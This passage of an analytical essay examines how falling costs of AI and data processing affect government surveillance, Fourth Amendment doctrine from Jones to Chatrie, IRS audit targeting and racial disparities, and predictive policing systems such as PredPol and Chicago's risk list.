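Some systems already in use have error rates much higher than one in a million. 404 Media's *Larry Ellison’s AI-Powered Surveillance Dystopia Is Already Here* describes weapon detectors in schools that identified notebooks as weapons and missed real weapons. An agency can save the money by not checking, but then the people it wrongly flags bear the consequences.

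#### Getting the pictures

Shops, landlords and householders own most American cameras, and no agency has a feed from all of them. To get one, the government would have to buy access, demand it or persuade the owners to share. Software for combining feeds already exists at the scale of a city. NPR's *Flock is catching flak* (2026) reports that police departments use "real-time crime center" programs to pool immense amounts of data, and that some experts find these more worrying than the number-plate cameras that get most of the publicity.

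Most police work would need far fewer than 100 million feeds. Suppose detectives want to search one day of footage from 1,000 cameras for a man in a red coat. Officers watching at ten times normal speed would need 2,400 hours, which would cost $120,000 at the FBI rate. At Patel's price, a model would do the first pass for $864. This kind of search is affordable now, and it depends much less on the model's accuracy, because the detectives are looking for one man on one day and can check a short list themselves.

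### What governments already use

Older video software could look for a few dozen things its makers had chosen in advance, such as a car of a certain colour. Newer tools accept a description in ordinary language. In *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes a *Financial Times* report on intelligence officers who search huge quantities of video for two men exchanging a bag, a person who has changed clothes several times in a day, or a vehicle with fresh paint. A European official whose country uses the technology in its own cities told the newspaper, "We are able to look for behaviour, not objects". Schneier has argued that computers and networks made mass surveillance possible, and that AI now makes mass spying possible by letting the state ask questions about what it has recorded.

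Anyone with cameras can buy the same ability. In November 2026, the video company 3dEYE announced that its customers could find a moment in their footage by describing it, and could turn any search into an alert that runs day and night. The press release is poor evidence of how well the product works, but it shows that such search has become an ordinary commercial feature.

American police have similar tools, including OS Investigate, sold by Flock, the company behind many of the country's number-plate cameras. *Flock’s new AI tool lets police search people by movement* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a *Wired* investigation, which found that officers can use the tool to look for people by how they travel, without a plate, a name or even a crime. Bambauer's filtered dragnet at least starts from an offence. *Flock Camera Logs Reveal Police Loitering Searches* (Corvin, 2026) describes 1,200 logs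 in which police used loitering as the label for pulling footage of people in cars and on foot. The logs don't establish how common this is nationally, but they do show officers using an expensive network for an offence so minor that few departments would ever have paid for a stakeout over it.

Dallas police are buying more AI cameras, which can detect crowds. The cameras also come with facial recognition, which the department says it does not plan to use (Wood, 2026, *Dallas police expand AI camera presence, say they won't use facial recognition*). The city has already paid for the capability, so only the department's policy prevents its use.

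The largest review of individuals covers foreigners who hold American visas. In August 2025 the State Department told the Associated Press that it was reviewing everyone with a valid visa, more than 55 million people, for overstays, crimes, support for terrorism, and other grounds for revoking a visa. If an official spent ten minutes on each file, one pass would take 3,500 full-time staff and cost about $460 million. If each file were 10,000 tokens long, a model could read them all for $55,000 at Patel's price.

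Much of that review can be done without AI, by matching databases to find overstays and arrests. Deciding whether someone's posts support a terrorist group requires reading them, and Axios had reported in March 2025 that the department would use AI to review the social media accounts of student visa holders. Officials have wide discretion to revoke visas, so someone who loses a visa this way may not have broken any law. The limited number of officials available to review these visa holders had been a large part of their protection.

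### From practical limits to legal ones

In his *Jones* concurrence, Alito wrote that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". He joked that the eighteenth-century equivalent of a GPS tracker would have been a very tiny constable hiding in a coach for weeks, which gave Bankston and Soltani their title. He would have treated long GPS tracking as a search and short tracking as acceptable, but he gave no prices and did not say where the line fell, except that four weeks was well past it. The legal scholar Stephen Henderson called the concurrence "an empirical opinion without any empirics".

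Harry Surden, a law professor, had described such protections in 2007 as structural privacy rights, which exist because an intrusion is expensive or difficult, even though no law forbids it. A new technology can quickly remove these protections, and Surden wanted policymakers to notice when that happened and replace the practical barrier with a legal one.

Orin Kerr, another law professor, proposed the theory of equilibrium adjustment, which holds that courts tighten the search rules when technology gives the police an advantage and loosen them when it helps criminals. Courts compare the new situation with the one just before the technology arrived, so they do not need to know what a constable could do in 1791. Kerr thinks judges are right to do this, but he criticized the *Jones* opinions for relying on what people expect the police to do, because hardly anyone knows what the police do.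 Bankston and Soltani offered their tenfold rule partly as an answer to this criticism, since prices do not depend on people's guesses about the police.

Equilibrium adjustment treats the old balance as the right one, and this weakness matters to victims. Paul Ohm, who wanted to measure the balance with statistics, suggested that a crime should take as long to solve today as it did in the past. Taken literally, that would prevent the police from improving on the low clearance rates that Bambauer reports. Kerr's version is looser, but it also gives no reason to think the old balance was good for people the police had failed.

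### *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*

The Supreme Court used Alito's reasoning in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating a string of robberies at Radio Shack shops had obtained a week of phone-mast records about a known suspect from his wireless carrier without a warrant. The Court noted that following someone for a long time used to be "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken", whereas the police could now trace anybody's past movements with a click. It held that obtaining seven days of such records was a search.

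*Chatrie v. United States*, decided by 6 votes to 3 on 29 June 2026, removed the seven-day limit. The police looking for the Virginia robber had obtained only two hours of data. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five members of the Supreme Court, held that obtaining this data was also a search. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but not with her reasons.

Cost is a secondary reason in Kagan's opinion. She repeats the argument from *Jones* and *Carpenter* and adds that Google's records let police reconstruct anyone's movements "with no real effort", but she gives no prices and sets no threshold. She also denies that the Fourth Amendment begins to apply only when an intrusion "goes too far", which leaves little room for a rule about a tenfold fall in cost. Her other reasons concern the data itself. Google located a phone to within 20 metres, could estimate which floor it was on, and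 logged its position about 720 times a day, compared with 101 for the records in *Carpenter*. Users also treated the record as a private diary of where they had been. If the data had been expensive to obtain, she would probably still have called the demand for it a search.

Alito dissented. He lists "costliness," along with precision and intrusiveness, among the features the Court has weighed in earlier cases, and he thinks two hours of tracking is too short to matter. Practical limits never kept police from following someone for two hours. Gorsuch, who would protect the data as Chatrie's property, also asked why two hours of digital tracking should invade privacy when an officer could lawfully have followed Chatrie for that long.

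Kagan replies that the police can choose with hindsight which hours to look at. At Bankston and Soltani's prices, a covert team could have followed Chatrie for two hours for about $500, but nobody suspected him on the afternoon of the robbery. To get the same record without hindsight, the police would have had to start before the robbery and follow everyone who went near the credit union or any other place where a crime might happen, which no police force could have done at any price.

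The case also shows how much depended on Google's cooperation. The company gave the police anonymous data on 19 phones. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson points out that the officers then asked for more data and account details for all 19, and narrowed the list to nine because Google insisted. The warrant did not require them to narrow it. In July 2025 Google moved these records from its own servers to its users' phones, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants. That decision did more to stop this kind of search than the warrant requirement had. Google received its first such warrant in 2016, then 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

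### What *Chatrie* leaves open

The Court left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid. Chatrie will probably gain nothing from his victory, because American courts usually admit evidence that police obtained in good faith under a warrant later found defective. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) predicts that the ruling will matter more for other companies, such as Starbucks, whose app collects precise locations and whose privacy notice sets no specific limit on keeping them.

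Protection for other digital records is less certain. Under the third-party doctrine, which dates from the 1970s, people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a business, such as a bank. Patel relied on this doctrine when he said that Americans had no protection for any data they share with a third party, a claim that was already too broad after *Carpenter*. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* argues that courts must now ask whether someone meant to share the information with the company or only left it there for safekeeping. Alito asked whether police will need a warrant for a person's Amazon purchases, Google searches or Venmo payments, and the majority did not answer. Police can still get bank records without a warrant, though these can show much the same things about a person's life.

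*Chatrie* does not settle whether police would need a warrant to link a thousand street cameras and search them in plain language. Kagan set *Knotts* aside partly because the beeper in that case followed a car on public roads, while a phone goes with its owner into homes and doctors' offices. A camera on a street corner records only the street. But with the linked cameras, police could follow a person across a city for weeks, which is close to what worried five justices in *Jones*. Stevens & Lee's *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy*, a law firm's commentary, notes that courts have struggled over whether it matters that data comes from a number-plate reader or from a camera on a pole.

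None of the opinions in *Chatrie* mentions data that the government buys, and Kagan's holding concerns police demands for a company's records. Patel says that agencies can buy personal data in bulk and read it without a warrant. A defendant could quote Kagan's statement that people who use their phones in ordinary ways are not sharing information that companies may then freely pass to the government. The government could answer that a company that sells its records does so voluntarily. If the government is right, the legal burden that *Chatrie* adds to a search applies only when the police demand the data, and an agency with enough money can avoid it by buying the data from a broker.

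## Tax audits and who gets checked

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency, can learn what most people earn without a warrant or a data broker, because the law requires employers and banks to report it. The agency needs auditors to check income that nobody else reports and claims that depend on a family's circumstances. One kind of audit can cost sixteen times as much as another, and that difference has influenced whom the IRS audits.

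### How an audit works

Americans calculate their own income tax each year and file a return, and the IRS accepts most returns as filed. In an audit, it requires the taxpayer to prove that some or all of the return is correct. An IRS employee meets the taxpayer in a field or office audit. In a correspondence audit, the IRS mails a letter asking for proof of a few items, such as a child claimed as a dependent. If the IRS receives no reply by the deadline, it generally disallows the claim and sends a notice of the additional tax it believes is owed.

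About 70 percent of recent audits were correspondence audits, which are conducted by mail (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*). They are cheap because the taxpayer does most of the work, and cheapest when the taxpayer never replies, since the examiner then has nothing to read. Failing to reply does not prove that the claim was false, because some people do not understand the letter or cannot get the documents.

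Correspondence audits suit the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which tops up the earnings of low-paid workers, including those who owe no tax. In 2014 a family with three or more children could receive up to $6,143. To claim for a child, a person must be related to the child and have lived with them for more than half the year, and the IRS can ask about both in a letter. It did 94 percent of its EITC audits by mail in 2014. In about two-thirds of all EITC audits, it held back the refund until the audit ended. The IRS has reason to check these claims because the rules are complicated and it pays out roughly a quarter of the credit in error.

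### Wages and cash

The IRS hardly needs audits to enforce the tax on wages. An employer withholds tax from each paycheck and later reports the year's total to the IRS. Banks and brokers send similar forms. Computers compare the forms with the return, and if the figures differ, the IRS proposes a correction by mail. It closed 987,460 of these matching cases in fiscal year 2025, about twice the number of audits it closed (497,621), according to the IRS's *Compliance presence*. If someone files no return, the agency can use the forms to prepare one.

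The IRS's *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024) gives the share of income that people misreport, broken down by what others report to the agency.

| Type of income | Share misreported |
|---|---|
| The payer reports it and withholds tax, as with wages | 1% |
| The payer reports it but withholds nothing | 6% |
| Little or no reporting by others, as with sole traders, farms and rents | 55% |

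The IRS projected that individuals would understate their 2022 tax by $381 billion, including $179 billion from the income in the last row. The percentages come from audits of 2014 to 2016 returns, adjusted for evasion that the auditors missed, and the projection assumes that people have behaved the same way since. Barry Johnson, who used to run the agency's research, says an update due in autumn 2025 is late (Johnson, in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*).

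We cannot tell from these figures alone whether reporting keeps people honest or whether honest people prefer salaried jobs. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes a Danish experiment that helps distinguish between these explanations. Auditors thoroughly checked a random half of a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers and did not audit the rest. The next year, randomly chosen people in both halves received letters threatening an audit.

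The working-paper version, *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, puts evasion at 0.3 percent for income that someone else reports and 37 percent for income that only the taxpayer reports. Others report 95 percent of Danish income, so overall evasion is about 2 percent, and nearly nine-tenths of it involves the remaining 5 percent of income. The letters are better evidence of cause, because the people who received them were chosen at random. Announcing a high probability of an audit brought in substantial extra revenue, according to *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research.

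Enforcement of the tax on wages is already nearly total, and it got there through withholding, forms and databases, without AI. Few people regard it as tyranny. The employer sends the government a single number, and the tax usually arrives on time, without an accusation or a punishment. But the system treats people unequally. A salaried nurse and a plumber who takes cash owe tax under the same law, but the difficulty of enforcement lets only the plumber choose how much to pay.

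### Audits and race

Tax returns do not ask about race, and computers choose most of the EITC returns for audit. Elzayn and colleagues studied whether audit rates still differed by race. They used about 148 million returns for tax year 2014 and the 780,000 audits that followed, an audit rate of 0.54 percent. They also used about 72,000 audits from 2010 to 2014 in which the IRS picked taxpayers at random and checked nearly every line of their returns.

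The team estimated each taxpayer's race from first name, surname and neighbourhood, assuming that these three clues are independent of each other within each race. For each taxpayer they calculated

P(Black) × P(first name | Black) × P(surname | Black) × P(neighbourhood | Black)

and then the same product for non-Black people. The chance that the taxpayer is Black is the first product divided by the sum of both.

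They used these chances to estimate the racial gap in audit rates in two ways. The first was a weighted average, in which a taxpayer with a 70 percent chance of being Black counts as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one. This understates the gap if, among people with the same estimated chance, those who are Black get more audits. The second was the slope of a line relating audits to the estimated chance. This overstates the gap if, within each race, people with a higher estimated chance get more audits, for instance because their names and neighbourhoods are also associated with poverty. They matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, which include race, and found that both conditions held, so the true gap should lie between the two estimates.

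By the weighted average, the IRS audited 1.24 percent of Black taxpayers and 0.43 percent of others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. By the slope, the gap was 1.34 points. These estimates imply that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. Correspondence audits account for 0.80 of the 0.81 points, and the IRS selected Black and non-Black taxpayers for field and office audits at almost the same rate.

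Most of the gap in audit rates between Black and other taxpayers arose among people who claimed the EITC. The IRS audited 3.00 percent of Black claimants and 1.04 percent of other claimants. When the researchers grouped claimants by how much tax they had understated, the IRS had audited Black claimants more often in every group. Black taxpayers are also more likely to claim the EITC, and the IRS audits claimants more than four times as often as other people, but this accounts for only about a fifth of the gap.

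### What the computer looks for

The IRS keeps its selection rules secret, but government documents describe the purpose of the Dependent Database, its main program for EITC audits. The program is meant to find people who do not qualify for the credits they claim, and it gives less weight to finding claimants who understate their tax by hiding income.

Elzayn and colleagues tested whether this choice of target mattered. They treated the randomly audited claimants as the whole population, ranked them in several ways, and simulated auditing the top 1.45 percent, the real audit rate for claimants. Some rankings used the errors that auditors had found, which no agency could know beforehand. Others used predictions based mostly on information the IRS has when it chooses whom to audit. These predictions came from a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees.

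| How the IRS picks claimants | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average understatement per return picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual audits, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% | n/a |
| Overclaimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Overclaimed credits, known | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| All unpaid tax, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| All unpaid tax, known | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

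*Simulations by Elzayn and colleagues, using the weighted-average method.*

When the simulated agency looked for all unpaid tax, the disparity reversed. A person can overclaim a credit only up to its maximum, but there is no such limit on hidden income. The people who owed the most had substantial business income but hid so much of it that they seemed poor enough to qualify for the credit, and they were disproportionately not Black.

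Mistakes about children show the opposite pattern. Auditors disallowed a dependent on about 27 percent of Black claimants' returns and 16 percent of other claimants'. The team did not study why, but suggests the reason may be lower marriage rates among Black Americans, combined with rules that stop people from claiming an unmarried partner's child even if they help support the child.

The target explains only part of the disparity. If the IRS had known exactly who had overclaimed credits, the gap would have been 1.08 points, but it was 1.96. The researchers suspect that uneven errors in the IRS's predictions contributed to the difference. For example, the birth certificates it uses to check family relationships are much more likely to lack the father's details when a Black taxpayer claims the child.

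### People who are cheap to check

Auditing an earned income tax credit (EITC) return with substantial business income costs the IRS $369.70 in staff time, compared with $23.09 for any other EITC return. If the agency chose its audits to target all unpaid tax, returns with substantial business income would rise from 3 percent of its EITC audits to 93 percent. By these figures, the average EITC audit would cost about $345 instead of $33.

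The change would still be worth the money. The IRS audited about 410,000 claimants for 2014, so the change would have cost roughly $127 million more and, going by the predicted rows of the table, uncovered about $1.7 billion more in understated tax. This is only a rough guide, because the simulations rely on audits far more thorough than a $23 letter, and the IRS does not collect everything its auditors find.

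But a manager with a fixed budget could buy only 40,000 audits of the new mix with the $14 million that paid for 410,000 mostly simple ones. Each would have to uncover about $61,000 to match the total from the simple ones. An agency short of staff can therefore choose the cheap audits without any prejudice, and its results per dollar will look good. Stuntz suggested that police turned to drug possession because it is cheap to prove, and a wrongly claimed child is similarly cheap for the tax agency to prove.

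Stanford's AI institute, HAI (2023), reported that Black taxpayers made up 20 percent of Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) claimants without business income but 10 percent of those with it. So when the IRS prefers returns without business income because they are cheap to audit, it also audits more Black taxpayers.

Cost is only part of the explanation. In 1997 House Republicans and the Clinton administration agreed to keep funding the credit in return for tougher enforcement, and audit rates for claimants have been high since. Congress does not require the IRS to put overclaimed credits ahead of other unpaid tax. The researchers found that targeting all unpaid tax would have selected fewer Black claimants than the IRS did, even with the number of audits of business returns held fixed. So the agency could have reduced the disparity within its existing budget.

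### Returns from auditing high earners

The IRS audits very rich people more often than most. For tax year 2021, it audited 6.6 percent of people reporting income of $10 million or more and 3.9 percent of those reporting $5 million to $10 million. The rate for people reporting $1 million to $5 million was 0.9 percent. That was lower than the 2014 rate for EITC claimants, although the IRS did many more audits in 2014.

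Research on the revenue from tax audits suggests that the IRS should audit more high-income people. Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025), in *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, estimate that an extra dollar spent on auditing people above the 90th percentile of income yields more than $12, compared with $5 for people below the median. The data cover in-person audits of returns for 2010 to 2014, which each initially brought in $14,283 and cost $6,418, according to the NBER's *Comparative Returns on IRS Audits by Income Groups*. People who have been audited also pay more tax in the following years, and Boning and colleagues find that this adds at least three times as much revenue as the audit itself.

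The study shows that high earners are the better target when the IRS uses the same expensive method on everyone. It leaves out correspondence audits, so it does not show that letters to poor families lose money. Poorer taxpayers become attractive targets mainly because the IRS can check them with a $23 letter.

### AI and a shrinking staff

In May 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told members of Congress that an "AI boom" would make up for some of the staff the IRS was losing (FedScoop's *IRS cuts may mean agency’s ‘AI efforts will not succeed,’ GAO says*). Staff in auditing and collection fell from 27,217 in autumn 2024 to 17,517 in January 2026, according to Taxgirl's *IRS Enforcement Revenue Fell To $93.8 Billion In 2025* (2026), which summarizes a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax. Revenue from audits fell by 35 percent in fiscal year 2025. New audits of individuals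 also fell, by 30 percent according to the inspector general, while figures from the Taxpayer Advocate, an office within the IRS, imply a fall of 39 percent.

Correspondence audits, which are cheap because they are done by mail, held up best. The extra tax that examiners proposed after these audits rose from $6 billion to $7.7 billion in the last year of the period, while the amount proposed after field audits fell from $24.1 billion in 2023 to $19.1 billion in 2025. New audits of partnerships fell by 76 percent over the two years. Most of that drop came in 2024, when the IRS was still hiring, and the inspector general blames reorganization and training delays as well as the later cuts.

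The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump’s Staffing Cuts* (2026) reports that the IRS division that audits small businesses and the self-employed started no new audits from March to September 2025. These taxpayers earn much of the income that no third party reports to the IRS.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 126 uses of AI at the IRS as of June 2025, up from 10 in 2022 (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). These figures overstate the growth, because the IRS had been using some of the systems for years before it listed them and the official definition of AI kept shifting. Of the 126 uses, 43 deal with tax compliance and fraud, and 18 of those were in operation. Typically a model gives each return a risk score, and an official decides whether to open an audit. The list also left out several AI tools that the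 IRS had hired contractors to provide for building criminal cases.

In the staff cuts, the IRS research group also lost 63 people who had worked on AI, about a tenth of its staff. AI had made it cheaper to choose cases, but one official told GAO that the agency might never use a model built to rank returns for audit, because there might be nobody left to do the audits. Officials also expected that fewer audits would produce less data for training new models.

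The agency also paid Palantir, a data-analysis company, $1.8 million for a trial of three AI models for choosing cases, *Money* (2026) reports, citing an article in *Tax Notes*. The IRS was using more than 100 systems and 700 methods to find its most valuable cases, according to an agency document. It is unclear whether the work with Palantir will continue. If one system replaced the 700 methods, its target would affect far more people than the Dependent Database does, and outsiders might not be able to find out what the target was. In 2024 GAO found that the IRS had tried a new AI method of choosing taxpayers for audit without documenting its key components.

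### If complex audits became cheap

The IRS would need to cut the cost of a business-income audit from $370 to about $34 to look for all unpaid tax among EITC claimants with the same number of audits and the same budget as in 2014. AI might make a large part of that cut possible, because much of the work is comparing bank statements and receipts with a tax return. The IRS also said in 2023 that it would study doing more of these audits by mail, which would save money even without AI.

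AI can make the simple audits cheaper too. If the cost of both fell tenfold, a business-income audit would still cost sixteen times as much as a letter about a claimed child, and a manager who cared only about results per dollar would still prefer the letters. The savings would change who gets checked only if they were larger for complex returns, or if the IRS changed its goal.

AI also cannot analyze income that left no record, such as cash paid to a plumber. GAO recommends more reporting by third parties, so this income would be treated more like wages. That would also give the government records of many more private payments. Because officials can use those records for other purposes, such as reclaiming welfare payments, this would increase the government's power more than faster audits would.

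A president who wanted the IRS to go after opponents could also reach far more of them if audits cost less. $5 million pays for about 780 in-person audits at the average cost of $6,418, but it would pay for about 147,000 at $34 each. That could cover the donors to a campaign or the members of a union.

Many of them would turn out to have made mistakes. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that excessive enforcement can undermine civil liberties. It says much of the unpaid tax comes from misunderstanding a complex code, which it wants Congress to simplify. The error rates for dependents among randomly audited claimants support the point about mistakes, at least for the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC).

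Cheap complex audits would probably make tax enforcement fairer between rich and poor, but they would also give the government power over more people. How the IRS chose returns would matter as much as what each audit cost. Computers choose, without human review, most of the audited returns that claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, so an examiner who dislikes a claimant has little chance to single that person out. People still help choose high-income returns, and Elzayn and colleagues could not rule out that the IRS treats similar taxpayers differently by race in that process. If software took over that choice too, discretion would pass from individual examiners to the officials who set the software's target.

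## Predictive policing and where officers are sent

Police departments face much the same choice as the tax agency, because they can send officers to only a few of the places where someone may be breaking the law. Predictive policing uses past data to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved, and directs police accordingly. A place forecast marks small areas on a map for extra patrols. A person forecast lists people whom the software rates as likely to commit a crime or become the victim of one.

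### How PredPol forecasts places

PredPol, an American company that later renamed itself Geolitica, sold the best-known place forecast. Its model comes from the study of earthquakes, which set off aftershocks nearby. Burglars, similarly, often return to a street where they have succeeded. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, divide the map into squares of 150 by 150 metres and calculate a crime rate for each:

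λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tₙᵢ))

- λₙ(t) is the expected rate of crime in square n at time t, for example in crimes per day.
- μₙ is the background rate of square n, which is high if the square had many crimes over the past year.
- tₙᵢ is the time of past crime number i in that square, and Σ adds up the effects of all the crimes before time t.
- θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off.
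- ω sets how quickly that effect fades, and e is the constant 2.718.

Suppose a square has a background rate of 0.02 crimes a day, or one every 50 days, with θ at 0.3 and ω at 0.1. A burglary there immediately raises the rate by 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, to 0.05. After a week about half of the increase remains, and after a month almost none.

In Mohler and colleagues' trials, the software repeated this calculation every morning on the past year's records, ranked the squares and marked the top 20 for each shift. It used the type, time and address of each recorded crime and nothing about individuals. An ordinary server can do this, so the low cost of the forecast does not depend on recent AI. The software also replaced little work, since the Los Angeles analysts who chose squares by hand spent only 1.5 to 2 hours a day on it.

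### How patrols feed the forecast

Predictive policing software learns from recorded crime, and police record more crime where they spend more time. For example, two areas, A and B, might each have 100 offences a month, with 60 recorded in A and 40 in B because officers used to patrol A more. The department has ten patrols, and each finds two offences a month wherever it goes. The department sends eight patrols to the area with more recorded crime and two to the other.

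| | Recorded in A | Recorded in B | A's share of the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| After 1 month | 76 | 44 | 63% |
| After 3 months | 108 | 52 | 68% |
| After 12 months | 252 | 88 | 74% |

*Illustrative figures.*

After a year, A seems to have almost three times as much crime as B. Its share of the records will keep rising towards 80 percent, its share of the patrols. If residents of each area also reported 30 offences a month, A's share would settle near 57.5 percent, because those reports don't depend on patrols.

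In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) tested PredPol's published model on drug crime in Oakland, California. They estimated where drug users lived by combining a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's demographics. Drug use was spread fairly evenly, but police records for 2010 contained about 200 times more drug arrests in two clusters of mostly poor, non-white neighbourhoods than elsewhere. They then ran the model on those records for every day of 2011. It would have sent extra patrols to Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. When they assumed that patrols would find 20 percent more crime wherever the model sent them, the model's predicted risk of crime in those places rose steadily.

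This was a simulation, and no Oakland officer followed its forecasts. *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias*, from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), acknowledges that the simulation also assumes people commit drug crimes where they live. Critics objected that PredPol works from crime reports, not arrests. Lum answered in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) that the Oakland data were crime reports too. But the type of crime matters more than the type of record, because a burglary victim usually has a reason to call the police and a drug buyer does not. Drug records therefore depend heavily on where officers look.

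*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models patrols with an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each of two areas. Each day the police draw a ball to decide which area to visit, then put it back. If they find a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour. When the areas have equal crime, the mix settles at a random proportion whose odds depend only on the balls in the urn at the start, so the police never learn that the areas are alike. When an officer has a 10 percent chance of finding a crime in one area and 11 percent in the other, the police end up going only to the second.

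Residents' reports make the error much smaller. For the two Oakland areas with the most recorded drug crime, survey estimates implied that 56.7 percent of patrols should go to the busier one. When it used only the crimes that officers found, the simulation sent all patrols there. If residents' reports carry half the weight, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives about 60 percent. The runaway loop is therefore mainly a danger for offences that nobody reports, such as drug possession.

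Ensign and colleagues also propose correcting the data by discarding some of the crimes officers find in each area, in proportion to how often they visit. In the example above, A gets eight of the ten patrols, so the department would discard 80 percent of the 16 offences its officers find there each month and 20 percent of the four they find in B, leaving 3.2 in each area. Police would need to record which offences their own officers discovered, and the method assumes that residents report crime equally well everywhere. Data from the gunfire microphones in Washington suggest that they do not.

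### What the trials found

The most favourable evidence comes from a trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day an analyst and the software separately mapped 20 boxes for each shift. Officers received one of the two maps, chosen at random, and did not know there were two kinds. They were told to "get in the box" whenever they had time, and could do what they liked there. The trial covered 510 days and targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

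The software chose places better than the analyst did. In the Southwest division, on days when officers did not use the software's map, 4.7 percent of the targeted crimes occurred in its boxes, compared with 2.1 percent in the analyst's boxes on equivalent days. The boxes covered a little over 1 percent of the division. Only 46 crimes occurred in the roughly 4,700 boxes the software drew on those days, or about one per hundred boxes. An officer who visited a box would almost never see the predicted crime, so any benefit had to come from discouraging offenders.

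Mohler and colleagues report that patrols guided by the software cut these crimes by 7.4 percent. They compared days when officers spent more or less time in the boxes, and found that every additional 1,000 minutes there was associated with about one fewer crime in the division. Officers averaged about ten hours a day in the boxes, which works out to 4.3 fewer crimes a week out of 58. Given the standard error, the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 14 percent.

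The comparison has a serious weakness because only the map was chosen at random, not how long officers spent in the boxes. Officers went there when they had no calls to answer, so a quiet day would have more patrol time and less crime even if the patrols achieved nothing. PredPol's two founders co-wrote the paper, and three of their co-authors served on the company's board of advisors.

Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler examined arrests in the same trial in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* Brantingham and Mohler founded PredPol. The three researchers concede that the data are too imprecise to show that the software reduced crime more than the analysts did.

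| | Days with the analyst's map | Days with the software's map |
|---|---|---|
| All arrests in the three divisions | 5,470 | 5,325 |
| Arrests inside the boxes | 169 | 326 |
| Black people arrested inside the boxes | 82 | 182 |
| Latino people arrested inside the boxes | 67 | 112 |
| White people arrested inside the boxes | 20 | 32 |

*Totals from the figures of Brantingham and colleagues, who adjusted one division for its smaller number of software days.*

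The software did not increase arrests overall, but it nearly doubled them inside the boxes. Arrests per recorded crime in the boxes stayed about the same or fell, so the extra arrests may simply reflect the extra crime there. Black people made up 49 percent of the arrests in the analysts' boxes and 56 percent in the software's, a difference that chance could explain. In Southwest, 62 percent of the software's boxes were still in place after 30 days, compared with 3 percent of the analyst's, so patrols fell much more heavily on particular blocks.

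Brantingham and colleagues compared software with analysts in a city that already had its own pattern of arrests, and they say the study cannot show whether that pattern was fair. They also warn that the result may not hold for offences over which officers have more discretion, the kind Lum and Isaac modelled. The Markup (2021), a technology news site, examined millions of real PredPol forecasts from 38 American police agencies and found that the software sent patrols disproportionately to poor, Black and Latino neighbourhoods. Because those forecasts relied largely on reported crime, the pattern could come from more crime or more reporting there, and the forecasts alone cannot separate the two.

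Police in Shreveport, Louisiana, tried a different model in 2012. Each month, the model estimated the chance of a property crime in every block-sized square. Three districts sent officers on overtime to the squares with the highest risk, and three similar districts sent them to places with recent clusters of crime. RAND, a research organisation, found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the first group, but the trial was too small to reliably detect a reduction of less than about 30 percent.

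According to RAND, when officers in two of the districts arrived, they looked for people who were breaking local ordinances or behaving suspiciously, and questioned them about burglaries. They searched anyone with a serious record or an outstanding warrant, and made an arrest if there were grounds. So a forecast of burglary led to stricter enforcement of minor rules against whoever was on that block. Someone breaking the same ordinance a few streets away was less likely to meet an officer.

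Crime fell by 8 and 9 percent in the two Atlanta police zones that first used PredPol in 2013, but those zones were not randomly assigned. More rigorous tests found smaller benefits, according to *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, an evidence review by the think tank R Street.

In 2023 The Markup checked 23,631 forecasts that the company had made for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. Fewer than 100 of them, under half a percent, matched a crime of the predicted type that someone later reported. For burglary the rate was 0.1 percent. A low rate does not prove that the forecasts were no better than chance, since the software in Los Angeles outperformed the analysts with about one hit per hundred boxes, but it does explain why a department might lose interest. A Plainfield captain told The Markup that officers had rarely used the software, if at all.

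### Lists of people

In late 2013 a Chicago police commander visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man with no violent record, and warned him not to commit any more crimes. McDaniel was on the department's list of people at high risk of involvement in gun violence. In *Predictions put into practice*, Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) evaluated the first version of the list for RAND. Police chose its 426 names with the help of a formula that counted how often a person had been arrested with someone who later became a homicide victim, or with an associate of such a victim.

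The formula was cheap to run on records the city already had. Saunders and colleagues used an arrest file of 873,281 people, 17,754 of whom had at least one link to a homicide victim. Police commanders received their part of the list with almost no instructions on what to do with it. In more than two-thirds of the presentations the team observed at police management meetings, nobody mentioned the list.

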